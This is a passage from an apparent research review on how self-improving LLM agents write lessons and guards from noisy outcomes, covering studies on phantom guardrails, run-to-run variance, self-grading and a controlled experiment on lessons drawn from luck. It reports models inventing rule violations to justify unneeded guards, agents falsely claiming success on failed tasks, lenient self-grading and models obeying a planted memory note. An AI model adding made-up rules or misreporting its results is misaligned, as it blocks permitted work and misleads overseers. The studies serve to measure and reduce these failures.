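Some failures have no decisive step. Rahman and colleagues judged each step by what the agent knew at the time, as Baron and Hershey would recommend, and found no single turning point in about 43% of failed runs. Those failures built up gradually over several weak decisions. ReasoningBank's instruction to reflect on the causes of a failure still calls for a lesson in those cases.

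Rahman and colleagues trained a small model, Scout, on labelled runs, and it located first mistakes more accurately than much larger general-purpose models. Scout's errors were also more evenly split between false alarms and missed mistakes, whereas the larger models tended towards one or the other. On software repair, about 39% of the runs in which GPT-5.5 reported a mistake contained none, while Claude Opus 4.6 missed the mistake in about two thirds of the runs that contained one.

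### Guards against a rule that nobody broke

In the extreme case, a model looks for the cause of a failure that never happened. *Phantom Guardrails* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) studied this in models that improve an agent's harness. Such a model reads logs of the agent's episodes and adds guards, which are small checks that block or repair an action before it takes effect. A guard works like a written lesson such as "never do X", except that a program enforces it.

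The logs came from an artificial board game on a grid of 16 squares. Each model saw 12 games of four moves each, and every move was labeled legal. The model could add any of four guards, or none. One guard would block a "special-rule violation". In the program, this guard applied only to an illegal castling move, which the software that generated the games couldn't produce, so the right answer was to leave the guard out.

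Five models each went through 12 runs of every version of the test:

| What the model saw | Runs that added the special-rule guard |
|---|---|
| Games with a real illegal move | 60 of 60 (correctly) |
| Legal games with no pattern | 0 of 60 |
| Legal games in which some squares happened to repeat | 15 of 60 |
| The same games, plus a note that the rules were complete | 0 of 60 |
| The same games, with a neutral instruction | 0 of 60 |
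| Legal games with a repeated square planted in four of them | 13 of 60 |
| Legal games with other planted patterns, such as corner squares | 0 of 180 |

In the 15 false cases, the models justified the guard by citing violations that had not happened. For example, glm-5.1 wrote that the agent had broken "the special rule that a cell cannot be played twice". The game has no such rule, and the log provided to the model marked all those moves as legal.

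Wang and colleagues found that three conditions had to hold together:

- The pattern resembled a familiar rule. Many board games forbid moving to an occupied square or limit repetition, but few have rules about playing in the corners.
- Nothing in the prompt ruled out further, unstated rules. A single sentence saying that the legality labels covered every rule was enough to stop the inventions.
- The instruction assumed that something had failed. The original instruction referred to "failing games" and asked for guards that would remove the failures. When it referred to "logged games" and asked for whatever guards they warranted, no model added the false one.

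With zero errors in 60 runs, the true error rate could still be as high as about 6%. But a fall from 15 to zero is too large to attribute to chance, and the second and third conditions are easy to change in a real system. The instruction matters most for agents that write lessons, since prompting them to explain why an attempt failed relies on the same assumption.

The effect came mostly from one model. Glm-5.1 invented a violation in 11 of its 12 runs, qwen3.7-max in three and deepseek-v4-pro in one, while the other two models never did. Without glm-5.1, the models invented violations in four of 48 runs with the repeated squares and none of 48 without a pattern, a difference that chance would produce more than one time in ten. Wang and colleagues later tested three more models and found two more invented violations in 36 runs, both by the weakest of the three. They didn't test any models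 from OpenAI, Anthropic or Google. These results don't show that most models invent violations.

The researchers also corrected a false alarm of their own. In an earlier test with security guards, models appeared to add unnecessary defences in 59 of 60 runs, but some of the supposedly harmless text contained real attacks, and other outputs seemed to come from the wrong tool. With both problems fixed, the models added defences in 12 of 60 runs when the text contained words like "password" and in nine of 60 when it contained neutral words, which is no real difference.

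### Why a loop that only adds rules keeps the false ones

A harness optimizer usually works in rounds. It proposes guards, a judge scores the result, and the guards that pass stay in place for the next round. Wang and colleagues used as the score the share of episodes in which no failure remains:

$$S = \frac{\text{episodes with no failure after the guards run}}{\text{all episodes}}$$

If all 12 games are legal, $S$ is 12/12 with no guards. Adding the false guard leaves $S$ at 12/12, so a judge that accepts any change that doesn't lower the score will accept the guard. Removing the guard would also leave the score at 12/12, so the score is never a reason to remove it. This loop had no step for deleting a guard anyway, and Agent Workflow Memory and ReasoningBank have no step for deleting their lessons either.

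A false guard therefore needs to get in only once. In live runs with the all-legal games, it had entered one of 60 harnesses after the first round, eight after the second, ten after the third and 11 after the fourth. If it has a chance $q$ of getting in on each round, the chance that it is there after $k$ rounds is

$$1 - (1 - q)^k$$

The measured $q$ was about 5%, which gives 19% after four rounds and would give 64% after 20. This projection assumes that every model is equally prone to the error, but 10 of the 11 entries came from two models. A long loop would therefore probably fill up with false guards under some models and stay free of them under others.

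One of those two, deepseek-v4-flash, had never invented a violation in the single-round tests. The loop's instruction was neutral and its prompt showed the perfect score, but the model's role was to propose additions. Wang and colleagues think the role itself put pressure on the model.

A stricter judge, which accepts only changes that raise the score, rejects the false guard when it is proposed alone but can accept it alongside a useful one. When four of the 12 games contained real failures, two of 60 runs proposed the false guard together with guards that fixed those failures. The score rose from 8/12 to 12/12, and the judge accepted the whole batch.

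Letting models delete guards helps, but it depends on accurate information. In a separate test, models that reviewed their guards removed a useless one 88% of the time, and 94% when they had an accurate record of what each guard had contributed. But when the record wrongly listed a useful guard as contributing nothing, they deleted it 96% of the time.

The program behind the false guard checked only for castling, so it never blocked a move and did no damage in this experiment. But if glm-5.1 had stored its invented rule as text, a later agent that followed it would have given up legal moves by refusing to play the same square twice.

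The only judge that rejected the false guard every time required evidence. For each guard, the model had to cite a game containing a failure that the guard would remove, and a program checked the citation. None of the 60 runs adopted the false guard, and all of them adopted both useful ones. This check works because the program can identify exactly which moves were illegal. An agent that writes lessons about websites or export tools rarely has a comparable check, and even its report of success or failure may be wrong.

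## Noisy outcomes, false successes and task order

A lesson writer starts from a reported outcome, which may not reflect how well the agent acted. An agent can pass a task in one run and fail it in the next. An evaluator can also record a failure as a success.

### Different results on the same task

In *On the Fragility of Self-Improving Agents* (2026), Ye, Li and colleagues at Salesforce measured how often an agent's results change from run to run. They ran an agent without memory three times on the 812 simulated web tasks of WebArena. It passed 54.8% of the tasks on average. It passed 65.4% at least once but only 43.3% in all three runs, so its result varied on 22% of the tasks, or about 180.

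About one in five successes came on a task that the agent failed in another run, and nearly one in four failures came on a task that it passed in another run. On SCUBA, a set of 267 tasks in customer-management software, almost half the agent's successes came on tasks it had also failed. These successes were not necessarily all lucky, since the agent may have made better decisions in the runs it passed.

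Newer models' scores also vary from run to run. In *ChiProgramBench* (2026), agents had to reconstruct circuits by experimenting on their pins. Between two runs of the same task, GPT-6 Astra's score differed by 15.4 points on average and Claude Opus 5.5's by 16.0. The gaps shrank to 11.0 and 7.1 points when the agents had guidance about what the circuit did. *Stochasticity in Agentic Evaluations* (2025) lists sources of variation including randomness in the model's choice of words, ambiguous tasks, tool errors and timeouts.

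An overall score can hide most of the noise in individual task results. In *MM-ToolSandBox* (2026), three complete reruns of GPT-5.4 gave success rates with a standard deviation of only 1.2 percentage points. If an agent's results on 180 of 812 tasks were coin tosses, its total would still typically vary by only about seven tasks, or less than one percentage point. Lucky and unlucky results mostly cancel out in the total, but not for a lesson writer that sees one episode at a time.

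### Failures recorded as successes

Agents often report success when they have failed. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (2026) compared agents' claims with the state of the environment after each task. On tau2-bench, a set of simulated customer-service tasks, agents falsely claimed success in 3% of their failures on telecom tasks and in 45% to 48% of their failures in some other areas.

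Language models were poor at catching these claims. Given one false success and one other episode, the best judge would pick out the false success at most 65% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Simple classifiers based on word frequencies reached 83%, so the text contained clues. *Self-Designed Evaluators and Warm Memory for Long-Horizon Agents* (2026) notes that language-model judges also often accept failed web trajectories. ReasoningBank normally relies on such a judge to decide which episodes succeeded.

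### Two memory methods, run again

Ye and colleagues then tested two memory methods: Agent Workflow Memory, which stores routines from successes, and ReasoningBank, which also writes lessons from failures. They used WebArena, SCUBA and VisualWebArena, a set of 910 web tasks that involve images. GPT-5-mini, an OpenAI model, was both the agent and the lesson writer. In each run, it worked through a whole set of tasks, adding to its memory as it went. They ran each experiment three times. They gave the lesson writer each benchmark's own grades, so a lenient model judge can't explain the results.

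The three benchmarks divide into 12 groups of tasks, which gives 24 comparisons for the two methods. The standard deviation between runs was higher with memory than without it in 17 of the 24, and more than 50% higher in 11. On the 180 tasks in the GitLab group, the best and worst runs were 4.4 points apart without memory and 7.8 with ReasoningBank. Ye and colleagues attribute the greater variation to small early differences that grow, because a chance result can change a lesson, which then changes later episodes.

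Three runs give only a rough estimate of a standard deviation, and both methods were compared with the same no-memory runs. In one SCUBA group, those runs happened to fall within 0.6 points of each other, which made both methods look several times more variable. With six runs on WebArena, ReasoningBank still varied more than the no-memory agent in five of six groups. But with two other models, GPT-OSS-120B and Gemini 2.5 Pro, it varied more in only 12 of 24 comparisons, as would be expected by chance. Success rates clearly vary between runs, but the evidence that memory increases the variation comes mainly from GPT-5-mini.

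ReasoningBank raised GPT-5-mini's average on WebArena from 54.8% to 56.3%. The p-value was 0.23, meaning that if memory made no difference, chance would produce a gap at least this large 23% of the time. With six runs of each agent, the gain was 1.4 points and the p-value fell to 0.07, still above the usual threshold of 0.05. A small benefit is therefore plausible but not established. Results also varied by task type, with a gain of seven points on shopping tasks and a loss of six on tasks that span several websites.

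Ye and colleagues suggest that memory helps less when the agent is already strong. But they also tested Gemini 2.5 Pro, which is weaker than GPT-5-mini on these tasks, and ReasoningBank raised its success rate by only two points, from 49% to 51%. Ouyang and colleagues originally reported a gain of more than seven points with the same model. The results are not directly comparable because the two teams used different harnesses and somewhat different sets of tasks, but the strength of the model can't be the whole explanation.

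### The same tasks in a different order

Earlier experiments with these methods usually presented the tasks in order of their identification numbers. Ye and colleagues noticed that this often put easier tasks first. In two of the three sequences they plotted, the no-memory agent's success rate started at around 75% and fell below 40% after about task 150. They shuffled the tasks in two different ways and repeated the experiments:

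| | No memory | Default order | First shuffle | Second shuffle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebArena, Agent Workflow Memory | 54.8% | 54.1% | 49.1% | 49.8% |
| WebArena, ReasoningBank | 54.8% | 56.3% | 49.8% | 50.7% |
| VisualWebArena, Agent Workflow Memory | 54.9% | 54.5% | 52.4% | 52.9% |
| VisualWebArena, ReasoningBank | 54.9% | 55.6% | 56.0% | 56.4% |

On WebArena, ReasoningBank's gain of 1.5 points became an average loss of 4.5 points when the tasks were shuffled. Useless lessons should have left the success rate at about 54.8%, so the drop suggests that the stored text did harm. In the first shuffle, GPT-OSS-120B also fell from 40.6% without memory to 37.0% with ReasoningBank, and Gemini 2.5 Pro fell from 49.0% to 48.0%. But on VisualWebArena, ReasoningBank did slightly better with shuffled tasks than in the default order.

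An agent that begins with easy tasks probably collects sound lessons before it meets hard ones, while one that begins with hard tasks has more failures to misread. Ye and colleagues did not test this directly, such as by putting the hardest tasks first. If neighbouring tasks are similar, shuffling also separates similar tasks, which could matter as much as difficulty. The no-memory agent attempted the tasks only in the default order. Order shouldn't affect an agent without memory, unless some tasks change a website in ways that affect later ones.

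Task order also affected the scores of ExpeL and another memory method in *The Past Is Prologue* (2026), which shuffled the training tasks and then tested each finished memory on HumanEval's short programming problems. The effect was smaller when a controller could reject proposed changes to the memory.

### What the agents had written down

Ye and colleagues read part of ReasoningBank's memory to find out what had gone wrong. Many of the lessons recommended using an API, an interface through which programs request data directly. This is often good advice, but the agent could only operate a browser, and the lesson writer had no information about this limit. Other lessons advised asking the user for confirmation, but no user was there to answer, so an agent following this advice could wait until it ran out of time.

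In one task, a user of a shopping site mentioned a jaw-clenching problem and asked to see something that might help. The agent was supposed to find a mouth guard, but it gave dental advice without looking at the shop, and failed. It then misattributed the failure and wrote a lesson about gathering a patient's details before giving medical guidance.

Another lesson came from a fault in the evaluator. The agent had to find out how much a customer had spent on a certain date and correctly answered "$0.00", but the evaluator rejected this because it didn't match the expected "0". The agent concluded that it should check for purchases made through other accounts or as a guest. This lesson addressed a failure that had never happened, even though the lesson writer had received the benchmark's official verdict.

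The closest example to a lucky success came from the map tasks. The agent had to say whether a university in Pittsburgh was within an hour's drive of the airport, but the map site did not show a route. The agent instead took the coordinates from the URL, calculated the straight-line distance with the haversine formula, and added 30% for bends in the road. This gave a drive of roughly 20 to 40 minutes, so it answered "yes" and passed.

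That was reasonable for a question with such a wide margin. But the agent stored the method as a "reliable fallback", though it would be unreliable for a question about the exact travel time. The lesson appeared at different points in different runs, and the earlier it appeared, the more often the agent retrieved it later. Ye and colleagues think this may be one reason results varied between runs.

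They then gave the lesson writer more to work with:

- the evaluator's rubric, which showed what the answer had to contain and which parts were missing
- feedback from the website on whether each click or text entry had worked
- an instruction to avoid lessons about APIs, other websites or asking for confirmation

Each addition helped a little, and together they raised ReasoningBank's success rate from 49.8% to 52.7% on the first shuffle and by 1.1 points on the second, without lowering it in the default order. Ye and colleagues say this closed 31% of the loss. They seem to measure the loss from ReasoningBank's result in the default order, since the average gain of two points is about a third of the drop from that result. Measured from the no-memory agent, the additions closed about 44%, which still leaves most of the loss unexplained.

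These experiments don't establish that luck caused the loss. Ye and colleagues did not count how many lessons came from chance outcomes, or remove those lessons to see whether the agent recovered. Some of the false lessons they found came from missing information about the task or the browser, which would mislead a lesson writer even if every outcome were repeatable. Ye and colleagues conclude that, without validation, an agent's memories are "merely unverified hypotheses rather than true lessons learned".

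### Agents that grade their own work

Outside benchmarks, agents often have to grade their own work. In *Memory Reward Inflation in Self-Improving LLM Agents*, Asadolahi, Amini and colleagues (2026) asked models factual questions and had them mark their own answers. Claude Haiku 4.5 approved 31% of its wrong answers, GPT-5.4 approved 41%, and GPT-5.4-mini approved 54%. The researchers caution against ranking the models by these figures because they checked each model's answers slightly differently.

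They then tested an agent on BIRD, a set of 1,534 questions to be answered by writing database queries. For each question, the agent retrieved the four most similar past episodes, along with the grades it had given them. It then wrote a query, graded it and stored the new episode. It approved 76% of its wrong queries and 90% of its correct ones. As a result, 42% of the episodes stored as correct contained wrong queries.

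The agent made more errors when it retrieved more of these false successes. Its error rate was 32% when none of the four retrieved episodes was a false success, and 61% when all of them were. Asadolahi and colleagues argue that errors feed on themselves, because a false success leads to new errors, some of which also enter the memory as successes. They calculate the share of approved episodes that are wrong as

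$$p = \frac{e\ell}{e\ell + (1-e)s}$$

where $e$ is the agent's error rate, $\ell$ is the share of wrong answers it approves, and $s$ is the share of correct answers it approves. With the 32% error rate from clean retrievals, the formula gives 28%. When they add the feedback from false successes, it gives 45%, close to the observed 42%.

However, the 32% may be too low a starting point, since questions that resemble correctly answered ones are probably easier. The relationship held within each of the benchmark's three difficulty levels, but questions can still differ within a level. The same agent without memory had an error rate of 47.6%. Entering that in the formula gives

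$$\frac{0.476 \times 0.76}{0.476 \times 0.76 + 0.524 \times 0.90} \approx 0.43$$

Lenient grading alone could therefore account for the 42%, with no feedback at all.

A further experiment provides better evidence that false grades do harm. Asadolahi and colleagues added a program that checked for signs of a wrong query without knowing the right answer. For example, it flagged queries that crashed, returned nothing or searched for a name that wasn't in the question. The program lowered the grades of flagged episodes but left everything else in the memory unchanged. About 90% of the flagged episodes were wrong. Averaged over two task orders, accuracy rose from 54.0% to 56.9%, and it improved in both.

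A stronger judge helped much less than a checker that looked up outside evidence. In a test on the factual questions, having GPT-5.4 regrade Claude Haiku 4.5's answers raised the correlation between grades and correctness from 0.22 to 0.32, while the checker raised it to 0.81. This comparison favours the checker, because looking up a fact is close to looking up the answer. But GPT-5.4 also tended to overrate the same answers that Claude Haiku 4.5 did, which limited how many grading mistakes it could correct.

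The BIRD agent was slightly more accurate with its self-graded memory (54.0%) than without memory (52.4%), despite the false successes. A memory can therefore contain many wrong episodes and still help on balance.

### Revisions promoted by luck

Some systems try a change to the agent several times before keeping it. This helps, but with only a few trials, a useless change can still be kept. In *Scale and Selection*, Wei, Tan and colleagues (2026) studied an agent that controlled a simulated robot arm. In each of 30 rounds, a second agent read the records of the first agent's attempts and proposed a revision to its harness. The revision replaced the current harness only if the first agent succeeded on more of the same fixed cases with it.

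With five cases, a single changed result moves the success rate by 20 points, so a revision can win "purely by luck". Wei and colleagues repeated the process with larger sets of cases and tested each final harness on 100 attempts at other tasks, where the original harness succeeded 51% of the time:

| Cases per round | Original harness on those cases | Final harness on those cases | Final harness on other tasks |
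|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 20% | 40% | 47% |
| 10 | 30% | 70% | 54% |
| 20 | 40% | 55% | 51% |
| 100 | 41% | 60% | 67% |

In the five-case experiment, the apparent doubling was a rise from one success to two. The original harness had also scored two out of five on the same cases in a separate evaluation, so the winning revision may have made no difference.

Wei and colleagues ran the process only once for each number of cases, and a success rate from 100 attempts has a standard error of about five points, so the results of 47%, 51% and 54% are too close to tell apart. Only the harness selected with 100 cases clearly improved on the original. Accepting every revision was worse. Even with 100 cases, the success rate on them rose from 42% to 47% by the fifth round, then fell to 34% by the eighth.

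Choosing the highest of several noisy scores favours lucky revisions. Suppose an agent succeeds on half its tasks, and none of 16 proposed revisions makes any difference. If each revision gets five fresh attempts, it has a 6 in 32 chance of at least four successes. The chance that at least one of the 16 does this well is

$$1 - \left(\tfrac{26}{32}\right)^{16} \approx 0.96$$

If the current harness scored three out of five, it will almost certainly be replaced by a revision that is no better. The best of the 16 revisions will score 87% on average, although its true success rate is still 50%.

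For larger tests, Hu and Tang (2026), in *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*, use a standard result about the highest of several random draws. If $K$ useless revisions each have a true success rate of $p$ and get $n$ independent attempts, the best score will be about

$$p + \kappa_K \sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

where $\kappa_K$ is 1.03 for four revisions and 1.77 for 16. With 100 attempts each, the best of the 16 would score about 59% instead of 87%. More attempts reduce the exaggeration, while more revisions increase it.

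Ranking lessons by how often episodes succeed after the agent reads them can lead to the same mistake. If 16 useless lessons are each read in five episodes, the top-ranked lesson will probably look excellent by chance.

Hu and Tang measured how much selection exaggerated scores when models rewrote their own instructions. In each round, a model proposed four versions and kept the best if it beat the current one. When the models chose between versions using 16 test items, the final instructions scored 13 to 20 points higher on those items than on new ones. With 256 items, the gap was 1 to 5 points. After the first round, only 4% to 39% of the proposed rewrites were real improvements, so most rewrites could win only by luck.

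A lucky winner can also block later improvements, because they have to beat its inflated score. Hu and Tang saw signs of this but did not isolate the cause. In Wei and colleagues' five-case experiment, one revision won in the third round and none of the next 27 replaced it.

Lin, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Endpoint Performance*, found a related weakness in agents that learned skills from simulated trading. The agents could write candidate skills that worked well on new episodes, but the updates they chose to keep were consistently worse. Lin and colleagues identify evaluating candidates, rather than generating them, as the main bottleneck.

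## A controlled test of lessons written from luck, October 2026

On an ordinary benchmark, nobody knows which failures were bad luck, so it is hard to tell how many false lessons luck produces. Nakayashiki avoided this problem by inventing the earlier episodes and choosing both the quality of each decision and its outcome. The experiment tested whether a lesson written from a chance outcome would change what the same model did next, even when the model could see the full record.

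### Two tools and a log

The experiment used 256 invented tasks that closely resemble the nightly export example. Each is a routine job, such as sending invoices or rebuilding a search index, and an agent can do it with either of two tools that cost the same. A log records each tool's results over its last 180 to 365 runs. The better tool succeeded in 80% to 93% of its runs and the worse tool in 50% to 70%, and the gap between them was at least 15 percentage points in every task.

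The program that generated the tasks also checked that no single further result could change which tool was the sound choice. It required the better tool's estimated success rate to stay at least 10 points higher even if that tool failed once more and the worse tool succeeded once more. The check assumes that failures are independent.

Nakayashiki scripted four short episodes for each task. In two of them the agent picks the better tool, and in the other two it picks the worse one. Each choice succeeds once and fails once, with a temporary error such as a service being briefly unavailable. The experiment then ran in three steps:

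1. A model reads one of the episodes and writes a lesson from it. It follows ReasoningBank's instruction for successes or the one for failures, depending on the outcome.
2. A fresh session of the same model receives the task, the log, the result of the previous run and one memory item, such as the lesson.
3. This lesson reader names the tool it would call first in the next run and gives a one-sentence reason. Nothing actually runs.

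The reader was told in the prompt that the log was authoritative, that both tools were working that day, and that the previous run was over. In half of the tasks, the log also included a statement that there had been no outages and that failures were independent one-off events.

The test used eleven models from eight companies, and each model read only lessons it had written. The models produced 33,789 lessons and 90,084 usable answers, at a total cost of $543.

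### Separating the lesson from the failure

A reader that switches to the worse tool after a failure may be following the lesson or reacting to the line in its prompt that reports the failure. The second possibility is serious because language models give recent results a lot of weight. *LLM Agents Display Human Biases but Exhibit Distinct Learning Patterns* (Horowitz and Plonsky, 2025) found that in repeated choices between two options, models tended to choose whichever had just done better. People sometimes did the opposite after a rare, surprising result.

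Nakayashiki therefore gave other readers the same log and the same report of the previous run, but different memory items. One of these items was a true but irrelevant fact about the job, formatted like a lesson. Readers who switch when given this item must be reacting to something other than a lesson.

Another alternative was the lesson the model had written from the same decision with the opposite outcome. If the better tool had failed, for example, the reader would see the lesson from the episode where it succeeded. Both lessons come from the same model and are about the same two tools. If only the lesson from the failure leads readers to switch tools, then reading a lesson about these tools isn't enough by itself to make them switch.

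The main measure for sound decisions was

$$\text{effect} = (\text{rise with the lesson}) - (\text{rise with the irrelevant item})$$

Each "rise" is the share of readers who choose the worse tool after a failure minus the share who choose it after a success. The lesson always comes from the outcome that the prompt reports. For poor decisions, Nakayashiki reversed the subtraction because the success is the chance outcome in those cases.

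### What the readers chose

The table shows how often readers chose the worse tool, averaged over the eleven models:

| Previous run | Lesson from that outcome | Lesson from the opposite outcome | Irrelevant item |
|---|---|---|---|
| Better tool failed (chance failure) | 11.6% | 0.4% | 0.4% |
| Better tool succeeded | 0.1% | 0.2% | 0.1% |
| Worse tool succeeded (lucky success) | 0.4% | 0.0% | 0.3% |
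| Worse tool failed | 0.0% | 0.4% | 0.1% |

After a chance failure, the effect was

$$(11.6 - 0.1) - (0.4 - 0.1) = 11.2 \text{ percentage points}$$

or +0.112 on a scale from 0 to 1, with a 95% interval from +0.097 to +0.126. Readers with the lesson chose the worse tool 326 times in 2,813 answers. Readers with the irrelevant item did so 11 times in 2,816, and all 11 answers came from one model, Qwen 3.8 Max. The failure alone hardly moved anyone.

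The lesson alone also had little effect. When the prompt reported that the better tool had just succeeded, readers with the lesson from its failure chose the worse tool only 0.2% of the time. The switching required both the lesson and the reported failure. One possible reason is that the reader learns of the same failure twice, once from the prompt and once from the lesson. Nakayashiki suggests testing this with a memory item that records the failure without giving advice, which the experiment didn't include.

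In the nightly export example, an effect of this size would cause about three extra failed exports in every 100 nights that follow a failure, because tool B succeeds 25 percentage points less often than tool A. This loss is modest and much smaller than the loss from the permanent avoidance that the hot stove effect predicts, since readers with the same lesson chose the better tool after it had succeeded. But the experiment did not follow readers after they switched. If the worse tool then happened to succeed while the old lesson was still in memory, a reader might keep using that tool.

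### Large differences between models

The average includes models that ignored luck entirely and one that followed it more than a third of the time. The first two columns of figures show how often each model chose the worse tool after a chance failure. The last column shows how often it followed a planted note containing an unexplained instruction to call the worse tool first on every run.

| | Irrelevant item | Lesson from the failure | Planted note, all situations |
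|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.8 Max | 4.3% | 39.1% | 53.6% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 0% | 27.7% | 21.0% |
| Mistral Large 4 | 0% | 16.9% | 23.4% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 0% | 12.5% | 54.6% |
| Kimi K3 | 0% | 12.5% | 0% |
| Grok 4.7 | 0% | 10.5% | 0.4% |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 0% | 5.1% | 0% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 0% | 3.1% | 0.4% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 0% | 0% | 0.1% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 0% | 0% | 0% |

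The first six models met the criteria that Nakayashiki set in advance for letting chance affect the next decision. Their effects ranged from +0.105 for Grok 4.7 to +0.352 for Qwen 3.8 Max. Qwen 3.8 Max and DeepSeek V4 Pro made more than half of all wrong choices, so a panel with different models could easily have averaged 5% or 20%.

Claude Opus 5.5, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol showed no effect. Each made no wrong choices in about 256 answers, though its true rate of wrong choices could still be slightly above 1%. Claude Haiku 5.5 and GPT-6 Luna showed small effects that passed an ordinary statistical test but not a stricter second one. In one answer, Claude Haiku 5.5 named one tool but argued for the other. If Nakayashiki had counted the tool it argued for instead of the one it named, the effect for that model would have passed the stricter test too.

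These results for individual models are exploratory. But if no model had a real effect, at least one of the eleven would meet the criteria only about 6% of the time, so chance is a poor explanation for the six that did.

The planted note was meant to test whether readers would follow bad advice at all. Kimi K3 never obeyed it, and Grok 4.7 obeyed it in four of 1,024 answers, but both followed lessons they had written from bad luck. A developer who tested these two models only with planted notes would have concluded that bad memories don't affect them.

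Filtering out lessons that named the worse tool would not have worked either. After a chance failure, 67% of Claude Opus 5.5's lessons named that tool and none of Grok 4.7's did, so the filter would have removed most of the harmless lessons from these two models and kept all of the harmful ones.

### When switching is a clear error

The effect was +0.042 in tasks whose log included a statement that failures were independent, and +0.181 in tasks whose log contained only the counts. About four fifths of the total therefore came from the second group.

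Only the first group contains clear errors. In the second, the failure could have been the start of a breakdown, which would make it sensible to try the other tool for a while.

How sensible depends on how likely a breakdown is. In the export example, tool A has an 85% chance of working tomorrow if its failures are independent, but only a 10% chance if they come from ten-night breakdowns. If $w$ is the probability that the breakdown account is the right one, tool A's chance of success tomorrow is

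$$0.85(1 - w) + 0.10w = 0.85 - 0.75w$$

This falls below tool B's 60% when $w$ is more than one third. An agent with no other information might reasonably be that suspicious. But the readers had been told that both tools were working and that the log had been stable for months, which makes the suspicion harder to justify.

The readers' behaviour also suggests that ambiguity alone wasn't enough to make them switch, since they almost always stayed with the better tool unless they also had a lesson from the failure. Even if all 11 wrong choices with the irrelevant item came from tasks with the less informative log, they would be under 1% of the answers in those tasks.

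The lesson gave them no new observation, since it came from a run already reported in the prompt. But the prompt described the memory items only as saved from earlier runs, so a reader could reasonably have assumed that a lesson summed up more experience than one failure and given it too much weight.

The comparison between the two groups is descriptive, because they contained different tasks. Nakayashiki did not compare the same log with and without the statement about independence.

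### From a failed backup to the wrong tool

One of the printed examples comes from Qwen 3.8 Max. The agent had to make a backup using one of two tools, Ellery or Aldous. Ellery had succeeded in 309 of its last 365 runs (85%) and Aldous in 196 of 365 (54%). According to the log, failures were independent. In the scripted episode, the agent chose Ellery because it was more reliable, and Ellery failed.

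The model's lesson was that if the first backup tool fails, the agent should try the other one "in the same run" before giving up. That is a reasonable general recovery plan, because if the job still has to be done tonight, the other tool has a 54% chance of doing it.

The reader then faced a new run in which neither tool had failed yet. It chose Aldous, reasoning that Ellery had just failed and that the stored guidance was to switch to the alternative immediately. It also mentioned that failures were independent, which should have led it to the opposite conclusion.

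Another session of the same model had the irrelevant item in its prompt instead of the lesson. It chose Ellery, explaining that the previous failure did not affect an independent run and that Ellery had the much higher success rate. The model could evidently reason correctly about the record, but it did not do so when given the lesson.

Claude Opus 5.5 wrote a much different lesson after a failed shipping request. It advised keeping the tool with the higher success rate, and its reader did so. It also made a useful point about the error, which was a missing confirmation. The booking might have gone through anyway, so the agent should check before anyone repeats it. An agent can therefore learn something about handling failures from an unlucky result, even when that result is no guide to which tool to choose.

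### Bad advice, or good advice in the wrong place

In the backup example, the lesson writer may have turned bad luck into advice against a good tool, or it may have written acceptable advice for one situation that the reader then applied to another. The experiment was not designed to separate these errors, and Nakayashiki did not measure how often each happened.

The backup lesson fits the second description better. A lesson by Grok 4.7 looks more like bad advice from the start. After a build tool that had succeeded in 155 of 180 runs failed once, the model wrote that an agent should not choose a tool from long-run averages alone. It recommended this for cases where the failures in the log are stable and independent, with no sign of an outage, which is when long-run averages are the best guide. But the same memory contained a plan for switching tools after an error, and the reader cited the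 error when it chose the worse tool.

Bad advice calls for a better lesson writer, but if readers misapply good advice, the harness could check that a lesson's condition holds before adding it to the prompt. Nakayashiki suggests testing lessons that explicitly limit a recovery step to the run in which the error occurred. Qwen 3.8 Max's lesson already had such a limit, and its reader ignored it, so stating the limit may not be enough.

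Another useful test would be to have models read one another's lessons. If Claude Opus 5.5 chose the better tool even with Qwen 3.8 Max's lessons, the weakness would lie mostly in how models read lessons rather than how they write them.

The wording of the instruction may explain why recovery plans appeared. The instruction printed in Ouyang and colleagues' ReasoningBank paper asks for generalisable insights, but the version in their released code, which Nakayashiki used, asks for "concrete, actionable recovery procedures" after a failure. The scripted agent stopped as soon as its tool failed, so trying the other tool was an obvious procedure to suggest. Nobody has run the same experiment with the printed instruction, which might produce fewer recovery plans.

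### Why lucky successes did so little

When the worse tool had succeeded by luck, the effect was +0.002, with a 95% interval from −0.001 to +0.005. Readers chose the worse tool 11 times with the lesson and 8 times with the irrelevant item. DeepSeek V4 Pro came closest to a real effect, with 8 wrong choices in 256 answers compared with none.

The statistician Mark Otto thought that dumb luck did the most damage to human decision-makers, but bad breaks did far more damage to these agents than dumb luck did. Nakayashiki suggests that the instructions may be responsible, because the one for failures is worded as if something was wrong. After a success, the instruction doesn't force the writer to endorse the choice of tool, and the log contains clear evidence against that choice.

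Another difference between the scripts could have contributed. The agent that chose the better tool explained that the tool was more reliable, while the agent that chose the worse one gave no reason. The second agent's choice may have looked arbitrary, which would have left the lesson writer with little to praise.

The finding also covers only one kind of lucky success, because every reader had a log showing that the lucky tool was worse. An agent that succeeds after skipping a check, or after reloading a page before submitting a form, usually has no record that contradicts the lesson it draws.

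*Hippo* (2026), a paper on a memory system for agents, describes a task to list the code repositories with more than 100 stars to which a user had contributed. There were none, so the correct answer was "N/A". The system accepted the result without a verified procedure behind it and stored a lesson to answer "N/A" if no repository passed the threshold. On three related tasks, agents retrieved this lesson and answered "N/A" although suitable repositories existed, failing all 24 attempts.

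As with the failed backup, the stored advice was correct as worded, but the agents applied it where its condition did not hold. A later version of the system excluded lucky successes and wrote a lesson on how to sort the repositories by stars and check the counts. With that lesson, agents succeeded in all 24 attempts. But the first lesson writer could see the correct answer and the second could not, so either that change or the exclusion of lucky successes could explain the improvement.

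### Two rewritten instructions

Nakayashiki tested two changes to the lesson writer's instruction. The first added a three-sentence note that told the writer to judge the decision by what the agent knew before the outcome, and to recommend a different action only if the decision had been unsound. Baron and Hershey's students endorsed this standard and then failed to follow it.

The second used the same neutrally worded instruction after successes and failures. It also let the writer propose no change: "If nothing about how the task should be done needs to change, say so."

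Averaged over all eleven models, the note reduced wrong choices after a chance failure from 11.6% to 7.5%, and the single instruction reduced them to 3.1%. The results for the six most affected models were uneven:

| | Original instruction | With the note | Single instruction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.8 Max | 39.1% | 33.1% | 6.6% |
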